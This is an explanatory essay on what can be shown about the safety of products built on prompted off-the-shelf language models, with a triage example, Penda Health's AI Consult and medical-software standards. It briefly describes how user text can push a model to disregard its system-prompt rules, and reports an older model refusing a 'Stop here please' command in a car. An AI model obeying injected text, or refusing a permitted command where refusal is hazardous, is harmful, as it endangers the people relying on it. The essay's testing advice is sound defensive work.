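# What can be shown about the safety of products built on prompted off-the-shelf AI models

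## The parts of such a product and the vocabulary of safety assurance

Many companies now build products around an artificial intelligence model that they did not train. They rent a commercial language model, or download one that its supplier has published, then write instructions for it in plain English and add some ordinary code. The general-purpose model is called an *off-the-shelf model*, and the company that builds the product around it is the *integrator*. Many of these products are harmless when they go wrong, but some give health advice or take commands in a car, where a bad output can injure somebody. Safety engineers have decades of experience showing that dangerous machines are safe enough to use, but most of their methods depend on knowing how the machine works inside, and an integrator does not know that about somebody else's model. It is not settled how much anyone can still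 show about the safety of such a product, or with what evidence, and the answer differs between parts of the product.

### From text to more text

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each *token* in its vocabulary, a word or word fragment, comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The computer draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. A three-hundred-word answer takes at least three hundred draws.

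The same procedure can sort things into classes. Lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) give the example of classifying the remark "I like Jackie Chan" as favourable or unfavourable. One gives the model a text that quotes the remark and stops just before naming its sentiment, then checks which sentiment word is more likely to come next. A product that rates the urgency of a patient's complaint does much the same with a longer text and different words.

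The model is an unusual component for a safety engineer because the same input can give different outputs on different days. An integrator can often set the system to pick the most probable token every time, which removes most of the variation, but the resulting answer may still be wrong. The model is also unusual because it treats an instruction as more input. The instruction changes the probabilities, sometimes so much that the output almost always complies, but no step in generating the output checks it against the instruction.

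### Prompt, wrapper and training

The *system prompt* is the text that the integrator places before every conversation to set the model's task and rules. A safety rule in the system prompt is a *prompt-level constraint*. It is in effect a request, because nothing forces the output to comply. The integrator controls the wording of the system prompt, but the user writes much of the remaining input, and the model processes all of it as one stretch of text.

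The *wrapper* is ordinary code around the model that filters the model's inputs, checks its outputs or decides which outputs may lead to action. The integrator writes this code and can read, test and repair every line.

Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn input into probabilities. The supplier trains the model first on a large amount of text and then on examples and ratings of good behaviour. A *trained safety mechanism* is either safe behaviour produced by changing the weights or a separately trained classifier that screens for danger. An integrator can further train an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and some suppliers sell a limited form of further training for commercial models. An integrator who works only on the prompt and wrapper gets the model as the supplier trained it. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins,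 Habli and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models in cars, defines such a model partly by the fact that the people who build on it control neither its data nor its training.

Researchers disagree about how far developers can rely on the prompt for safety. Feakins and colleagues report early success for system prompts in general use, but regard them as unproven in safety-critical work until someone tests them in the setting concerned. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, expect both prompting and further training to be imperfect, because a model has huge numbers of individually rare defects. They conclude that nobody can assure a system of this kind without some external check. Their two-page position paper offers no measurements.

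### A triage assistant

One invented example is an out-of-hours triage assistant, which people write to when their doctor's practice is closed. It asks about their symptoms, rates how urgently they need care and tells them where to get it. It handles 1,000 conversations a day, 50 of them about real emergencies. Its main hazard is rating an emergency as less urgent than it is.

| Part | What it does | Who controls it | How an emergency can get past it |
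|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model, reached through an API (an interface for other programs) | Asks the questions, rates the urgency, writes the advice | Supplier | The output is a lower rating |
| System prompt | Instructs the model to send suspected emergencies to the emergency services | Integrator | The output does not follow the instruction |
| Word list | Forces that advice when a listed phrase appears | Integrator | The patient uses other words |
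| Format check | Rejects any output without a valid rating | Integrator | The rating is valid and wrong |
| Nurse | Reviews flagged cases | Health service | Nothing flags the case, or the nurse misjudges it |

Suppose a woman writes that her father has gone grey and clammy and that his jaw aches. Those can be signs of a heart attack, but if the word list contains only "chest pain" and "can't breathe", nothing in her message matches it. Recognising the emergency then depends on the model and its prompt. If the model outputs "routine" in the correct format, the format check accepts it, and the nurse never sees the case because nothing has flagged it. The man stays at home even though the word list, the format check and the nurse have all worked as designed.

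### Hazards and safety functions

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses Knight's definition of a *safety-critical* system: one whose failure could cause loss of life, significant damage to property or damage to the environment. The triage assistant meets this definition, but a product that uses the same model to draft letters for a town council presumably does not.

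A *hazard* is a situation that could cause harm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a wrong dosage rate on a syringe pump. Engineers work backwards from the hazard to its possible causes, and forwards from the known ways each component can fail to the effects on the whole system. They then design the system so that no single failure can cause the hazard. For a long time, engineers assumed that a system was safe if it operated as intended. According to the paper, the introduction of autonomous functions, such as those in cars, has led them to examine the intended function as well. The case of the man with the aching jaw shows why this is necessary, since most of the triage assistant worked as its designers intended.

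A *safety function* is something that must happen to prevent a hazardous event or reduce its consequences. The International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic safety systems, gives the example of a valve that should open in 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from rupturing. IEC (2022) distinguishes the safety function from *safety integrity*, the probability that the system performs the function under the stated conditions. The standard sets numerical targets for safety integrity.

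Like the valve, the word list has a condition that a machine can test and an action that follows without any judgement. The rule in the system prompt requires judgement, because no instrument can detect a suspected emergency. It is hard even to tell when the function has failed. Testers use the word *oracle* for the procedure that decides whether an output was a failure. A pressure gauge and a stopwatch are enough for the valve, but the prompt's rule may need a panel of doctors, who will sometimes disagree.

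Simple functions also fail, often because of errors in their specification. In a study of 34 incidents with control systems, published by HSE Books and summarised by IEC, the specification was the primary cause in 44 per cent of cases. A word list with no phrase for an aching jaw would be a specification error.

### Safety, reliability and security

People use "reliability", "safety" and "security" loosely, which is a problem when someone offers a good score on one as proof of another. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, defines reliability as sustained performance of the required service under stated conditions, safety as freedom from intolerable harm, and security as protection against threats, including deliberate attack.

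An assistant that keeps recommending a closed pharmacy to people with colds is unreliable but hardly dangerous. An assistant that is usually right but dangerous is more worrying. If the triage assistant never rated anybody as an emergency, it could still be right in 950 of its 1,000 daily conversations while failing every patient who needed emergency care. If an outsider gained access to the word list and emptied it, that would be a security breach, and it would become a safety problem as soon as the next patient with chest pain wrote in.

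Zhao also stresses that reliability is a property of a model in a particular use. Two groups can run the same software and encounter its faults at very different rates because they give it different inputs. The *operational profile* describes how often different inputs and conditions occur in real use. The triage assistant's rate of fifty emergencies in a thousand conversations is one part of its profile. A full profile would also cover how patients describe their symptoms, which languages they use, and how many write on behalf of someone else.

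### Assurance and the safety case

*Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) also uses the phrase "justified confidence", and applies it to reliability and similar properties as well as to safety. The definition in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that the confidence covers a system only within its defined scope and must last throughout the system's life. Both conditions matter for the triage assistant. If patients start to write in a language that nobody tested, or the supplier replaces the model, the earlier evidence may no longer justify confidence, even though the integrator has changed nothing.

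A *safety case* sets out those grounds. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes the much-cited definition in the UK's Defence Standard 00-56: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. The regulator set goals, and operators had to argue that they met them. Other British industries followed, several after their own disasters.

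The method has a mixed reputation. Habli and colleagues, who are advocates, concede that a safety case can sink into paperwork, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006. They also pass on the critics' complaint that robust evidence for the method's effectiveness is lacking, and grant that industries adopt it because it looks sensible. Specialists disagree about how to challenge one, too. McDermid and colleagues like the idea of an opposing team that writes a "risk case" against it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan answer that the UK Ministry of Defence has already reviewed that idea and rejected it. (Habli is an author of both papers.)

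An integrator has the most trouble with the requirement that a safety case cover the whole life of a system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development; test flights without crashes are only one part of the safety argument. The supplier of an off-the-shelf model made the equivalent decisions without a triage service in mind, and the integrator may never learn what they were.

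### Upstream and downstream

McDermid and colleagues call the two sides of this divide *upstream* and *downstream* assurance. The supplier does upstream assurance, which concerns the general model. It usually addresses what the model could do in anybody's hands, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyber-attack, and the usual evidence is test scores and *red teaming*, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. Downstream assurance concerns a product in its setting and is the integrator's job. It starts from hazards and relies heavily on the arrangement of parts: backups, components that differ enough not to fail together, and a few components of very high quality. They give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it must limit its force when it touches a frail person, while in a factory the main requirement may be that maintenance staff can switch off its autonomy before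 they start work.

Upstream evidence about a model does not automatically apply to the product built on it. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* argues that safety is largely meaningless outside a system context. Feakins and colleagues provide an example from cars. They spoke 30 commands to a published voice-control system and ran it with four different models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, politely refused the command "Stop here please". Upstream, a refusal usually counts as the cautious output, but in a moving car it is a hazard. The three newer models all chose to stop, but using a newer model did not prevent every failure. In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, the speech transcriber lost the command to slow down and move right and passed on an empty text, and the model selected a move to the left. As Feakins and colleagues say, 30 commands can show that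 such failures exist but not how often they occur.

For health software in England, developers and adopters share the downstream work. According to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, DCB0129 applies to developers and DCB0160 to adopters, and both must assess the risks. In the invented example, the developer would be the integrator and the adopter would be the health service. In its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, NHS England asked manufacturers and users how to improve the two standards. Advances in AI are among the reasons for the review, and the consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to a notice from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC).

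An integrator who cannot see into the model has roughly two options, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) contrast in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*: distrust the model and guard it with parts that people understand better, or establish that the model itself deserves trust. In their 2025 paper, they argue firmly for guarding, but acknowledge that if a task needs AI, checking the result probably will too. For example, a second model could reread each triage conversation. But McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will likely share limitations, so both may miss the same patient.

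Zhao notes that the requirement on a component has to follow from what the whole system must achieve, with the other safeguards taken into account, so the integrator cannot determine how good the model must be by looking at the model alone. If the word list catches forty of the fifty daily emergencies, the model and its prompt have to catch the other ten, which are probably harder to recognize because the list has already caught the patients who used obvious phrases. If the list catches only five, the model and prompt have to catch the other forty-five.

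## How the products are built, and the case for and against safety rules in the prompt

The triage assistant is invented, but the makers of one real medical product have published its prompts. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where more than 100 clinical officers see over 1,000 patients a day. Clinical officers train for three years, then practise under supervision for one, and they treat patients of all ages with all kinds of complaints. Penda built a tool called AI Consult to catch their mistakes during the visit, while they can still order another test or change a prescription. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool and reports a study of nearly 40,000 visits, in which clinicians who had it made fewer errors. Some of the researchers work for Penda and others for OpenAI, which supplies the model,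 paid for the study and advised on the tool's further development. The paper is therefore a good source on the tool's design, but a less independent one on how well it works.

### From decision trees to a prompt

Penda had already tried ordinary code. In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees into its electronic medical record, the program in which clinicians document each visit. The trees produced reminders for some common conditions. Within 12 months, adherence to guidelines at Penda rose from the national baseline of 40 per cent to over 90 per cent, though Penda was also working on quality in other ways at the time. But the trees helped only with the conditions they were written for, and clinical officers still had trouble taking histories, reaching diagnoses and managing patients.

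In February 2024 Penda introduced a first version of AI Consult, in which clinicians could click a button to get a language model's comments on the visit so far. Penda's staff rated none of 100 sampled outputs as unsafe, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored correct advice. The button was also a weak safety net, because a clinician who has overlooked something has no particular reason to click it. The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background of every visit and is the one Korom and colleagues studied.

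Penda already had rules in code that worked well within their scope. It chose a prompted model to handle cases those rules did not cover, and accepted that the model would be less predictable.

### What happens during a visit

The medical record program calls the model whenever a clinician moves on after typing in one of five fields: chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications. Each call starts a new conversation with two messages. The first is a system prompt, which differs between stages of the visit but is the same for every patient. The second contains patient data, such as age, temperature, pulse and complaint, and what the clinician has written so far. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the text sent to OpenAI contains no patient identifiers, and the model was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

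The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in a format the program can process. Green produces a tick. Yellow produces a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red produces a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

In one published case, a clinician prescribed metronidazole, a drug for certain bacterial and parasitic infections, to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea, although the laboratory had found no parasites in the child's stool. The model returned Red, with the reason that the drug was not indicated, and the clinician removed the metronidazole and kept the rehydration salts. Korom and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the tool, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

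Much of the engineering took place outside the prompt, to fix problems that rewording it would not have solved. Penda first planned to call the model when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In testing, acknowledging a red alert triggered another call to the model, which then assessed a half-written note and could produce another red alert, and so on. Engineers fixed this by changing the code that triggers calls. Responses became slow when many clinicians began using the tool at once, so Penda rewrote more code to bring the average response time below three seconds.

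Speed also affected the choice of model. Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, do better on hard medical questions, but Penda decided that advice had to arrive quickly or clinicians would not use it.

### Thresholds made of words

The published system prompts begin by describing the model as a decision support system for clinical officers in Nairobi. They then define the three colours, list some principles, fix the output format and give worked examples. Korom and colleagues also mention a summary of relevant clinical guidelines. Some of the text is very specific to the local setting. For example, a blood pressure reading is not expected for a child under 12, and a test that only a larger hospital can do should not count as missing.

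The prompt for vital signs has four worked examples. A 24-year-old with a sore throat and normal readings is Green. A four-year-old with stomach pain is Yellow because nobody has measured her upper-arm circumference, a check for malnutrition. A woman who is 34 weeks pregnant, with a headache, blurred vision and a blood pressure of 170/110, is Red. A four-year-old with a cough and difficulty breathing is also Red because nobody has recorded the child's respiratory rate.

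The boundary between the colours therefore depends on wording, and Korom and colleagues describe setting the thresholds as primarily a prompt engineering problem. If there are too many red alerts, clinicians begin to ignore them. In early tests, the tool returned Red when details of the patient's history were missing. The requests for these details were not unreasonable, but clinicians would have had to drastically change how they document a history, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. The prompt for clinical notes now contains a line labelled "Dialed-up threshold", under which a missing sexual history does not justify Red for a patient with a mild sore throat. Penda also added examples to make sure that missing vital signs would produce Red.

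The effects of rewording a prompt are harder to predict than those of moving a numerical cut-off. Suppose a conventional classifier gives each patient a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm above 0.7. If the designer moves the cut-off to 0.8, some alarms disappear and no new ones can appear, and she can count the difference in advance on old records. Rewording a prompt offers no such guarantee. A sentence about sore throats may change the output for a patient with stomach pain, and the designer can only find out by running the old cases again.

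The vital-signs prompt also contradicts itself. Its definition of Yellow includes respiratory complaints with no recorded respiratory rate, but its principles and its example of the child with the cough treat the same omission as Red. Ordinary code can also contain conflicting rules, but a programmer can trace which one will take effect. The example probably makes the model more likely to answer Red, but nobody can confirm that by reading the prompt.

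### Other products

Makers of other medical products have described them in less detail. VDE (2025), a German technology association, announced that Prof. Valmed was the first AI-supported tool for clinical decision support to be certified as a class IIb medical device in the European Union. Class IIb means medium to high risk, according to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*. A notified body, an organisation authorised to check devices against EU rules, issued the certificate. The product uses a language model to search a database of validated medical sources and answers doctors' questions with references. Prof. Valmed's chief executive says on the website of T-Systems, a business partner, that all recommendations are verifiable.

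Engineers call this design *retrieval-augmented generation*. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that confining the model to supplied text leaves less opportunity for invented content, but that the search adds a new way to fail, since it can fetch the wrong documents. References help only if the doctor has time to look them up.

VDE (2024) reported that a test centre it had founded with the German state of Hesse had supplied development and testing tools for Prof. Valmed and was validating the product for approval. This is not improper, but it means VDE is not independent of the product. The certificate and the references also do not show where the product's safety rules are. They could be in a prompt, in code that limits answers to the database, or in the model's training, and an outsider would need different evidence for each.

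Rhazes Clinician is a web application for doctors in which *agents*, language models that can call other software, carry out specialised tasks. Sarvari (2025) describes the methods behind two of these tasks, clinical decision support and medical coding (translating a patient's record into standard codes). The paper lists GPT-4 as a keyword, which suggests that the product uses an off-the-shelf model. It calls for independent validation and large studies of the effect on patients. If an integrator divides the work among several agents, the safety rules may be spread over several prompts, and an expert who approves each prompt separately could miss a gap between them.

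An integrator can know things about how a product will be used that the model's supplier does not. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that when someone asks a bare language model to rewrite a text, a general safeguard cannot determine whether this helps a non-native speaker or a plagiarist. Khan Academy knew that the users of Khanmigo, the teaching assistant it built on a language model, would be pupils, and Khanmigo has mechanisms to detect such misuse. Penda likewise knew which tests its clinics could do. The system prompt is the easiest place to put such knowledge.

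### Why integrators put safety rules in the prompt

The first reason to put safety rules in the prompt is that they can cover more cases than a word list. The list missed the man with the aching jaw, but a model given a safety rule in its prompt might catch him, because it can connect his daughter's description to a heart attack even if nobody anticipated that description. Penda moved away from decision trees for the same reason.

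Prompts are also quick to correct. In the first month of use, AI Consult raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. OpenAI lists this among the problems Penda dealt with that month, and the published prompt's line about children under 12 is presumably the correction. Editing such a line takes minutes, and the next call can use the new version. Finding out what else the edit changed takes longer, so the speed of a safe correction depends mostly on how fast the integrator can repeat its tests.

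Quick corrections help most when a few faults cause most of the failures. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in which two systems each have one serious failure per million uses. The first has 100 faults, each of which appears once in 100 million uses. The second has 100,000 faults, each of which appears once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, the first system's operators will have seen all its faults and can correct them. The second system's operators will have seen about 1 per cent, and correcting those will reduce the failure rate by about 1 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby expect serious failures in language models to follow the pattern of the second system.

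The best reply is that a good prompt edit removes a whole class of failures. The line about blood pressure, for example, applies to every child under 12, not only the one whose visit exposed the problem. After each correction, an integrator should check whether the edit generalises by trying the new prompt on fresh cases of the same type as well as on the case that led to the complaint. If only the original case improves, the product is like Koopman's second system.

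Another advantage is that experts can read the rules. A Kenyan paediatrician with no training in programming can read the prompt for vital signs and object to a threshold, which she could not do with the weights of a trained classifier. Anyone who reads the prompt closely can find the contradiction about respiratory rates, which supports this kind of review. But the contradiction remained in the published version, so errors can be missed even when the rules are readable. Even a perfect review of the instructions would not show how often the outputs follow them.

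Prompting also needs very little data. Penda's prompt for vital signs has two examples of Red. Training a classifier to recognise the same emergencies would take many labelled cases, and emergencies such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, are uncommon in any one clinic. If two examples are not enough, newer models can take hundreds in a prompt. An integrator who leaves the weights alone also avoids a risk mentioned by Bloomfield and Rushby, that further training will accidentally weaken the supplier's protections. But prompting saves data only on building the product. To find out how many emergencies the prompt misses, Penda would need about as many labelled emergencies as if it had trained the model itself.

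Finally, Korom and colleagues argue that prompting a general model has an advantage because any model can take its place. If a better or cheaper one appears, Penda can switch to it and keep its prompts. The voice-control tests by Feakins and colleagues show how a newer model can help, since only the oldest model refused to stop the car. But Bloomfield and Rushby fear that as models improve, integrators will trust them more and remove the external checks, making the finished products less dependable.

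### The model as its own guard

Bloomfield and Rushby are the best-known critics cited here of safety rules that the model itself has to apply. In their longer report, they use the image of the fox guarding the henhouse for a slightly different practice, Anthropic's training of its model Claude on a written list of principles, with a second AI system judging which responses fitted the list. They immediately add that such techniques seem to be rather effective.

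They argue that any system that acts on the world needs some representation of its situation, and that a guardrail relying on the same representation as the rest of the system offers no protection when that representation is wrong. If the triage assistant's model processes the message about the grey and clammy father as a description of flu, it will give a low rating. The prompt's rule about emergencies will make no difference, because the model has not represented the situation as an emergency.

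This objection is weaker against AI Consult, where the prompt guards against a human clinician's errors. Only the clinician has examined the patient, and the clinician and the model acquired their medical knowledge in very different ways, so there is some reason to hope that they will make different mistakes. The model also gives a reason for each alert, which the clinician is qualified to judge, unlike a patient reading the triage assistant's advice. If the model misses an error, the patient gets the same care as without the model, unless the clinician has come to rely on the green tick. That reliance is a risk because people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely, as Bloomfield and Rushby note.

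An integrator can copy part of this arrangement by using a second model call to do the checking, with its own prompt and no access to the first call's conclusion. McDermid and colleagues' warning about shared limitations still applies. Suppose each call misses 10 emergencies in 100. If the misses are independent, both calls miss only 1 emergency in 100. If both calls miss the same patients, they still miss 10, and the second call adds cost without catching any more emergencies. Testing each call separately shows a 10 per cent miss rate in either case, so the integrator has to run both calls on the same emergencies and count the ones that both miss.

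Bloomfield and Rushby list careful prompting among the ways to check a system while it runs. They also think developers of specific applications might be able to use prompts to add useful controls, "albeit with weak assurance", and would like to see someone pursue this. They claim that internal guardrails may well bring a benefit but that nobody can assure it. Measuring joint misses in a large enough test would answer part of that claim for the kinds of patient tested.

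### Rules without an exact meaning

Engineers verify a component by comparing its behaviour with a specification. Parts of a prompt are too vague to serve as a specification, although it looks like one. Penda's prompts use terms such as "critical omission" and "tangential information", and a note with the worked examples for clinical notes states that they are not exhaustive rules and that clinical context should decide. A few of the rules are less vague.

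| Rule in Penda's prompts | Could ordinary code apply it? |
|---|---|
| If all vital signs are missing, return Red | Yes, by checking for empty fields |
| Children between 6 months and 5 years should have an arm measurement, or height and weight, on record | Yes, by checking the age and the fields |
| If the notes deny a fever and the temperature is 40 °C, return Red | Partly: the temperature is a number, but the denial is somewhere in free text |
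| If there is no abdominal examination in a possible appendicitis, return Red | No: something has to recognise a possible appendicitis |

The first two rules have an exact meaning, so a tester can determine with certainty whether an output complied. A few lines of code would apply them every time, so there seems to be little reason for an integrator to leave them to a model alone. The objection is really about rules like the last one, which are the rules Penda wanted a language model for.

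Defenders of prompts can answer that instructions to people are no more exact. A hospital that tells its nurses to call a doctor if they are worried has not defined "worried", yet it can ask experienced staff whether the nurses call in the right cases. But experienced staff disagree with each other. When two doctors independently rated the same visit in Korom and colleagues' study, their agreement on whether there was an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, depending on the type of error, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When ratings agree this little, it takes many cases, with several doctors rating each, to tell a good prompt from a mediocre one.

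The same disagreement can help show whether the fault lies in the prompt's wording or in the model. An integrator could give several doctors the prompt's definitions, have them assign colours to a set of records, and run the model on the same records. If the doctors' colours vary widely, the wording is at fault and the integrator should rewrite the prompt. If the doctors mostly agree but the model's colours differ from theirs, the wording is probably fine and the problem is the model, so the integrator may need a different model or a check outside it.

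### Instructions and patient text in one input

A prompted product gives the model its rules and the user's words together as text, so the user's words can affect whether the model follows the rules. In a program that controls a pressure valve, the rules are kept apart from the measurements, and no gauge reading can alter them. Some people deliberately write text that gets a model to disregard its instructions, but users can also influence the model this way without meaning to. For example, a patient who describes chest pain may add that she is sure it is nothing and hates to waste anyone's time. A nurse would probably discount the remark, but it might change the model's output.

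Penda met a harmless version of this problem. Its record system automatically inserts the words "Severity and duration: Not recorded" next to the chief complaint, even when the clinician has described both in the notes. A model may treat this phrase as information about the visit and conclude that the clinician left something out. Penda responded by adding an instruction to the prompt for investigations, explaining where the phrase comes from and directing the model to the clinician's notes. It could presumably also have removed the phrase in code before calling the model.

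How much the shared channel matters depends on who writes the input. Only clinicians type into AI Consult. They have little to gain from misleading it, and much of what they enter goes into separate fields. The triage assistant accepts whatever the public sends. Its integrator can choose a model that the supplier has trained to give the system prompt priority over the user's text. This should reduce the problem, but the protection then depends on a trained safety mechanism as well as the prompt.

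The accidental version is simple to test for. Bloomfield and Rushby mention in their position paper that one can probe a system for bias by running it several times with slightly different inputs. The integrator of the triage assistant could similarly add apologies, jokes and reassurances to messages about real emergencies and count how often the rating falls. Since the medical facts are the same in each pair of messages, this test mostly avoids the problem of doctors disagreeing. It cannot show what a determined attacker would achieve, because an attacker will look for wording that the testers did not try.

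### A model that someone else changes

The safety of AI Consult depends on the combination of Penda's prompts and GPT-4o, and Penda controls only the prompts. Substituting another model, a freedom that Korom and colleagues count in favour of prompting, could therefore change how safe the tool is. For example, Penda used the line about the "Dialed-up threshold" to make the threshold more lenient because the tool was returning Red too often. A different model might not have that tendency, and the same line could then suppress alerts that Penda wants, even if the prompt had not changed since the doctors approved it.

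The usual way to prevent unannounced changes to the model is *version pinning*, which means fixing the product to one dated release. But suppliers eventually withdraw old releases. An integrator with an open-weight model can keep its own copy indefinitely, although it then misses the improvements that were supposed to be an advantage of prompting. So the integrator will have to compare models sooner or later, and for that it needs a good collection of recorded cases with known answers.

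Overall scores are not enough for this comparison. Suppose the old model missed 10 of 100 recorded emergencies and the new one misses 8. If all 8 are among the original 10, the new model is better, because it corrects two misses and adds none. But if 5 of the 8 are patients whom the old model rated correctly, the integrator has five new failures that its earlier corrections did not address, and it may want to know what they have in common before switching.

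Penda can already make such comparisons on current patients. AI Consult has a *shadow mode*, which calls the model and stores its responses without showing them to the clinician. During the study, Penda used it to record which alerts clinicians without the tool would have received. Shadow mode could also run a new model or a reworded prompt alongside the existing version for a few weeks. At more than 8,000 calls a day, this would quickly find many cases for doctors to review because the two versions returned different colours. However, it would not detect cases in which both versions wrongly returned Green.

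## What safety standards ask of a bought-in component

Manufacturers were putting other people's software into dangerous machines long before language models were available. The maker of a hospital infusion pump, for example, may buy the operating system from a general software company but must still convince a regulator that the pump is safe. Standards bodies and regulators have therefore developed procedures for components that a manufacturer cannot fully examine. An integrator can follow some of these procedures with a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers and which the product accesses over the internet. Other procedures require documents that the supplier keeps private or never had a reason to write.

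### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304 is the international standard for the life cycle of medical software. Its American edition is *Medical device software* (2016), from the medical instrumentation association AAMI. The standard sets out processes for development, maintenance, risk management, problem resolution and configuration management (tracking exactly which version of each part is in the product). It classes a component like the pump's operating system as SOUP, "software of unknown provenance" (or "pedigree"). *Managing Software Supply Chain Risk in Medical Devices* (2023), a white paper from the vendor GrammaTech, describes SOUP as software whose development, verification and validation are largely unknown.

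A hosted language model fits that description, but this does not disqualify it. Almost every medical device with software contains SOUP, including operating systems, drivers, encryption modules and database engines, according to *SOUP IEC 62304 Compliance Guide for Medical Device Manufacturers* (Chen, 2026). The maker has to identify each item, assess its risks, document it and keep monitoring it once the device is on sale.

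A maker can do this for an operating system because it has a published specification. A programmer who asks it to open a file gets either the file or an error code, and anything else is a bug. Bloomfield and Rushby say engineers must show three things about conventional software: the specification satisfies the requirements, the program satisfies the specification, and any part of the program that nobody required is harmless. They call this last property *innocuity*. Their example is a product that needs only a few trigonometric functions but includes the whole software library that contains them.

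A language model is an extreme case of the oversized library. The triage assistant needs a model that can ask about symptoms and rate urgency, but the model it gets can also recommend drug doses and argue with a patient about vaccines. With an ordinary library, the maker can often show that the unwanted functions never run, because no line of code calls them. An instruction in the prompt not to discuss doses gives no such guarantee. The integrator could get closer to that guarantee with a wrapper that accepts only a rating from the model and then shows the patient advice that doctors wrote beforehand. The model could still generate a wrong dose, but the patient would never see it. However, the assistant could no longer answer questions in its own words.

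The prompt may or may not count as software under the standard. AAMI describes the standard's processes as applying to software that runs on a processor or that other software executes, "for example an interpreter". A model processes a system prompt but does not execute it line by line as an interpreter would. The integrator would be wise to treat the prompt as software anyway, and can do so without the supplier's help. When Penda reworded its thresholds, it was trying to change which patients set off an alert, and in a conventional device that would be a change to the program. *Safety from the Systems to Patient Levels* (Bitterman, 2024), a talk by a Harvard radiation oncologist to a committee that advises the US regulator, recommends keeping numbered versions of prompts.

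### The FDA's questions

The US Food and Drug Administration gives more specific guidance on the evidence in *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), the current edition of a document it first issued in 1999. The guidance covers generally available components whose life cycle the device maker cannot claim to control completely, but the maker is still responsible for the device's safety. The guidance is not binding, so a maker can propose a different approach that satisfies the law.

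Most of the guidance consists of questions for the maker to answer. An integrator's answers depend partly on whether it rents the model or downloads one with open weights.

| What the FDA wants to know | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Which version is it? | The supplier's name for the release | The exact files |
| What hardware and software does it run on? | Mostly known only to the supplier | The integrator chooses both |
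| Why is it appropriate, and what are its design limits? | The supplier's general statements and the integrator's own tests | The same |
| How do you know it works? | Tests on the product's own cases | The same |
| Is there a current list of bugs? | No complete list | No complete list |
| How do you keep out a wrong version? | Compare the name of the release | Compare the files |
| Were the developer's methods good enough? (riskier devices only) | Whatever the supplier discloses | The same |

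Downloading the model solves the problems with versions. The FDA says a device should ideally check at startup that it has the right software and, if it does not, warn the operator and shut down to a safe state. A few lines of code can confirm that a downloaded model's files are unchanged, but for a hosted model, code can check only the supplier's label, so the check will still pass if the supplier changes something without changing the label. Bitterman lists updates that users do not know about among the risks of language models, and recommends regular tests on a fixed set of cases. The integrator of the triage assistant could run 200 recorded conversations through the model every night and look for changed ratings. That would reveal a large change in the model but could easily miss a small one.

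The bug list is a problem with either kind of model. An entry in a conventional list might state that a function returns the wrong date in leap years, so the maker can avoid the function or correct its result. Faults in a language model are seldom that specific. Bitterman showed an exam question about how the cancer drug leuprolide works, then the same question with the brand name Lupron, and cited research that found language models surprisingly fragile when drug names change. Adding "may fail on brand names" to a bug list would not help a maker decide which patients are at risk.

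The FDA expects test results from the supplier as well as from the device maker. Suppliers publish many, but often on the wrong kind of question. The question about leuprolide is multiple choice, with four options and an answer key. Bitterman contrasted it with a message from a man who has had hot flashes for a week and wants to know whether his prostate cancer treatment is the cause and what he should do. His message has no answer key, and nobody has a reliable way to grade the replies automatically. The integrator will have to collect a statistically adequate number of such messages and pay doctors to judge the replies.

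The last row of the table applies when a software failure could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. For these devices the FDA recommends "Enhanced" documentation, which includes assurance that the component's developer used appropriate and sufficient methods and that somebody will maintain the component. A maker has to judge the risk before considering any safeguards. The triage assistant would therefore presumably need Enhanced documentation even if a nurse reviews flagged cases, because a missed heart attack can kill.

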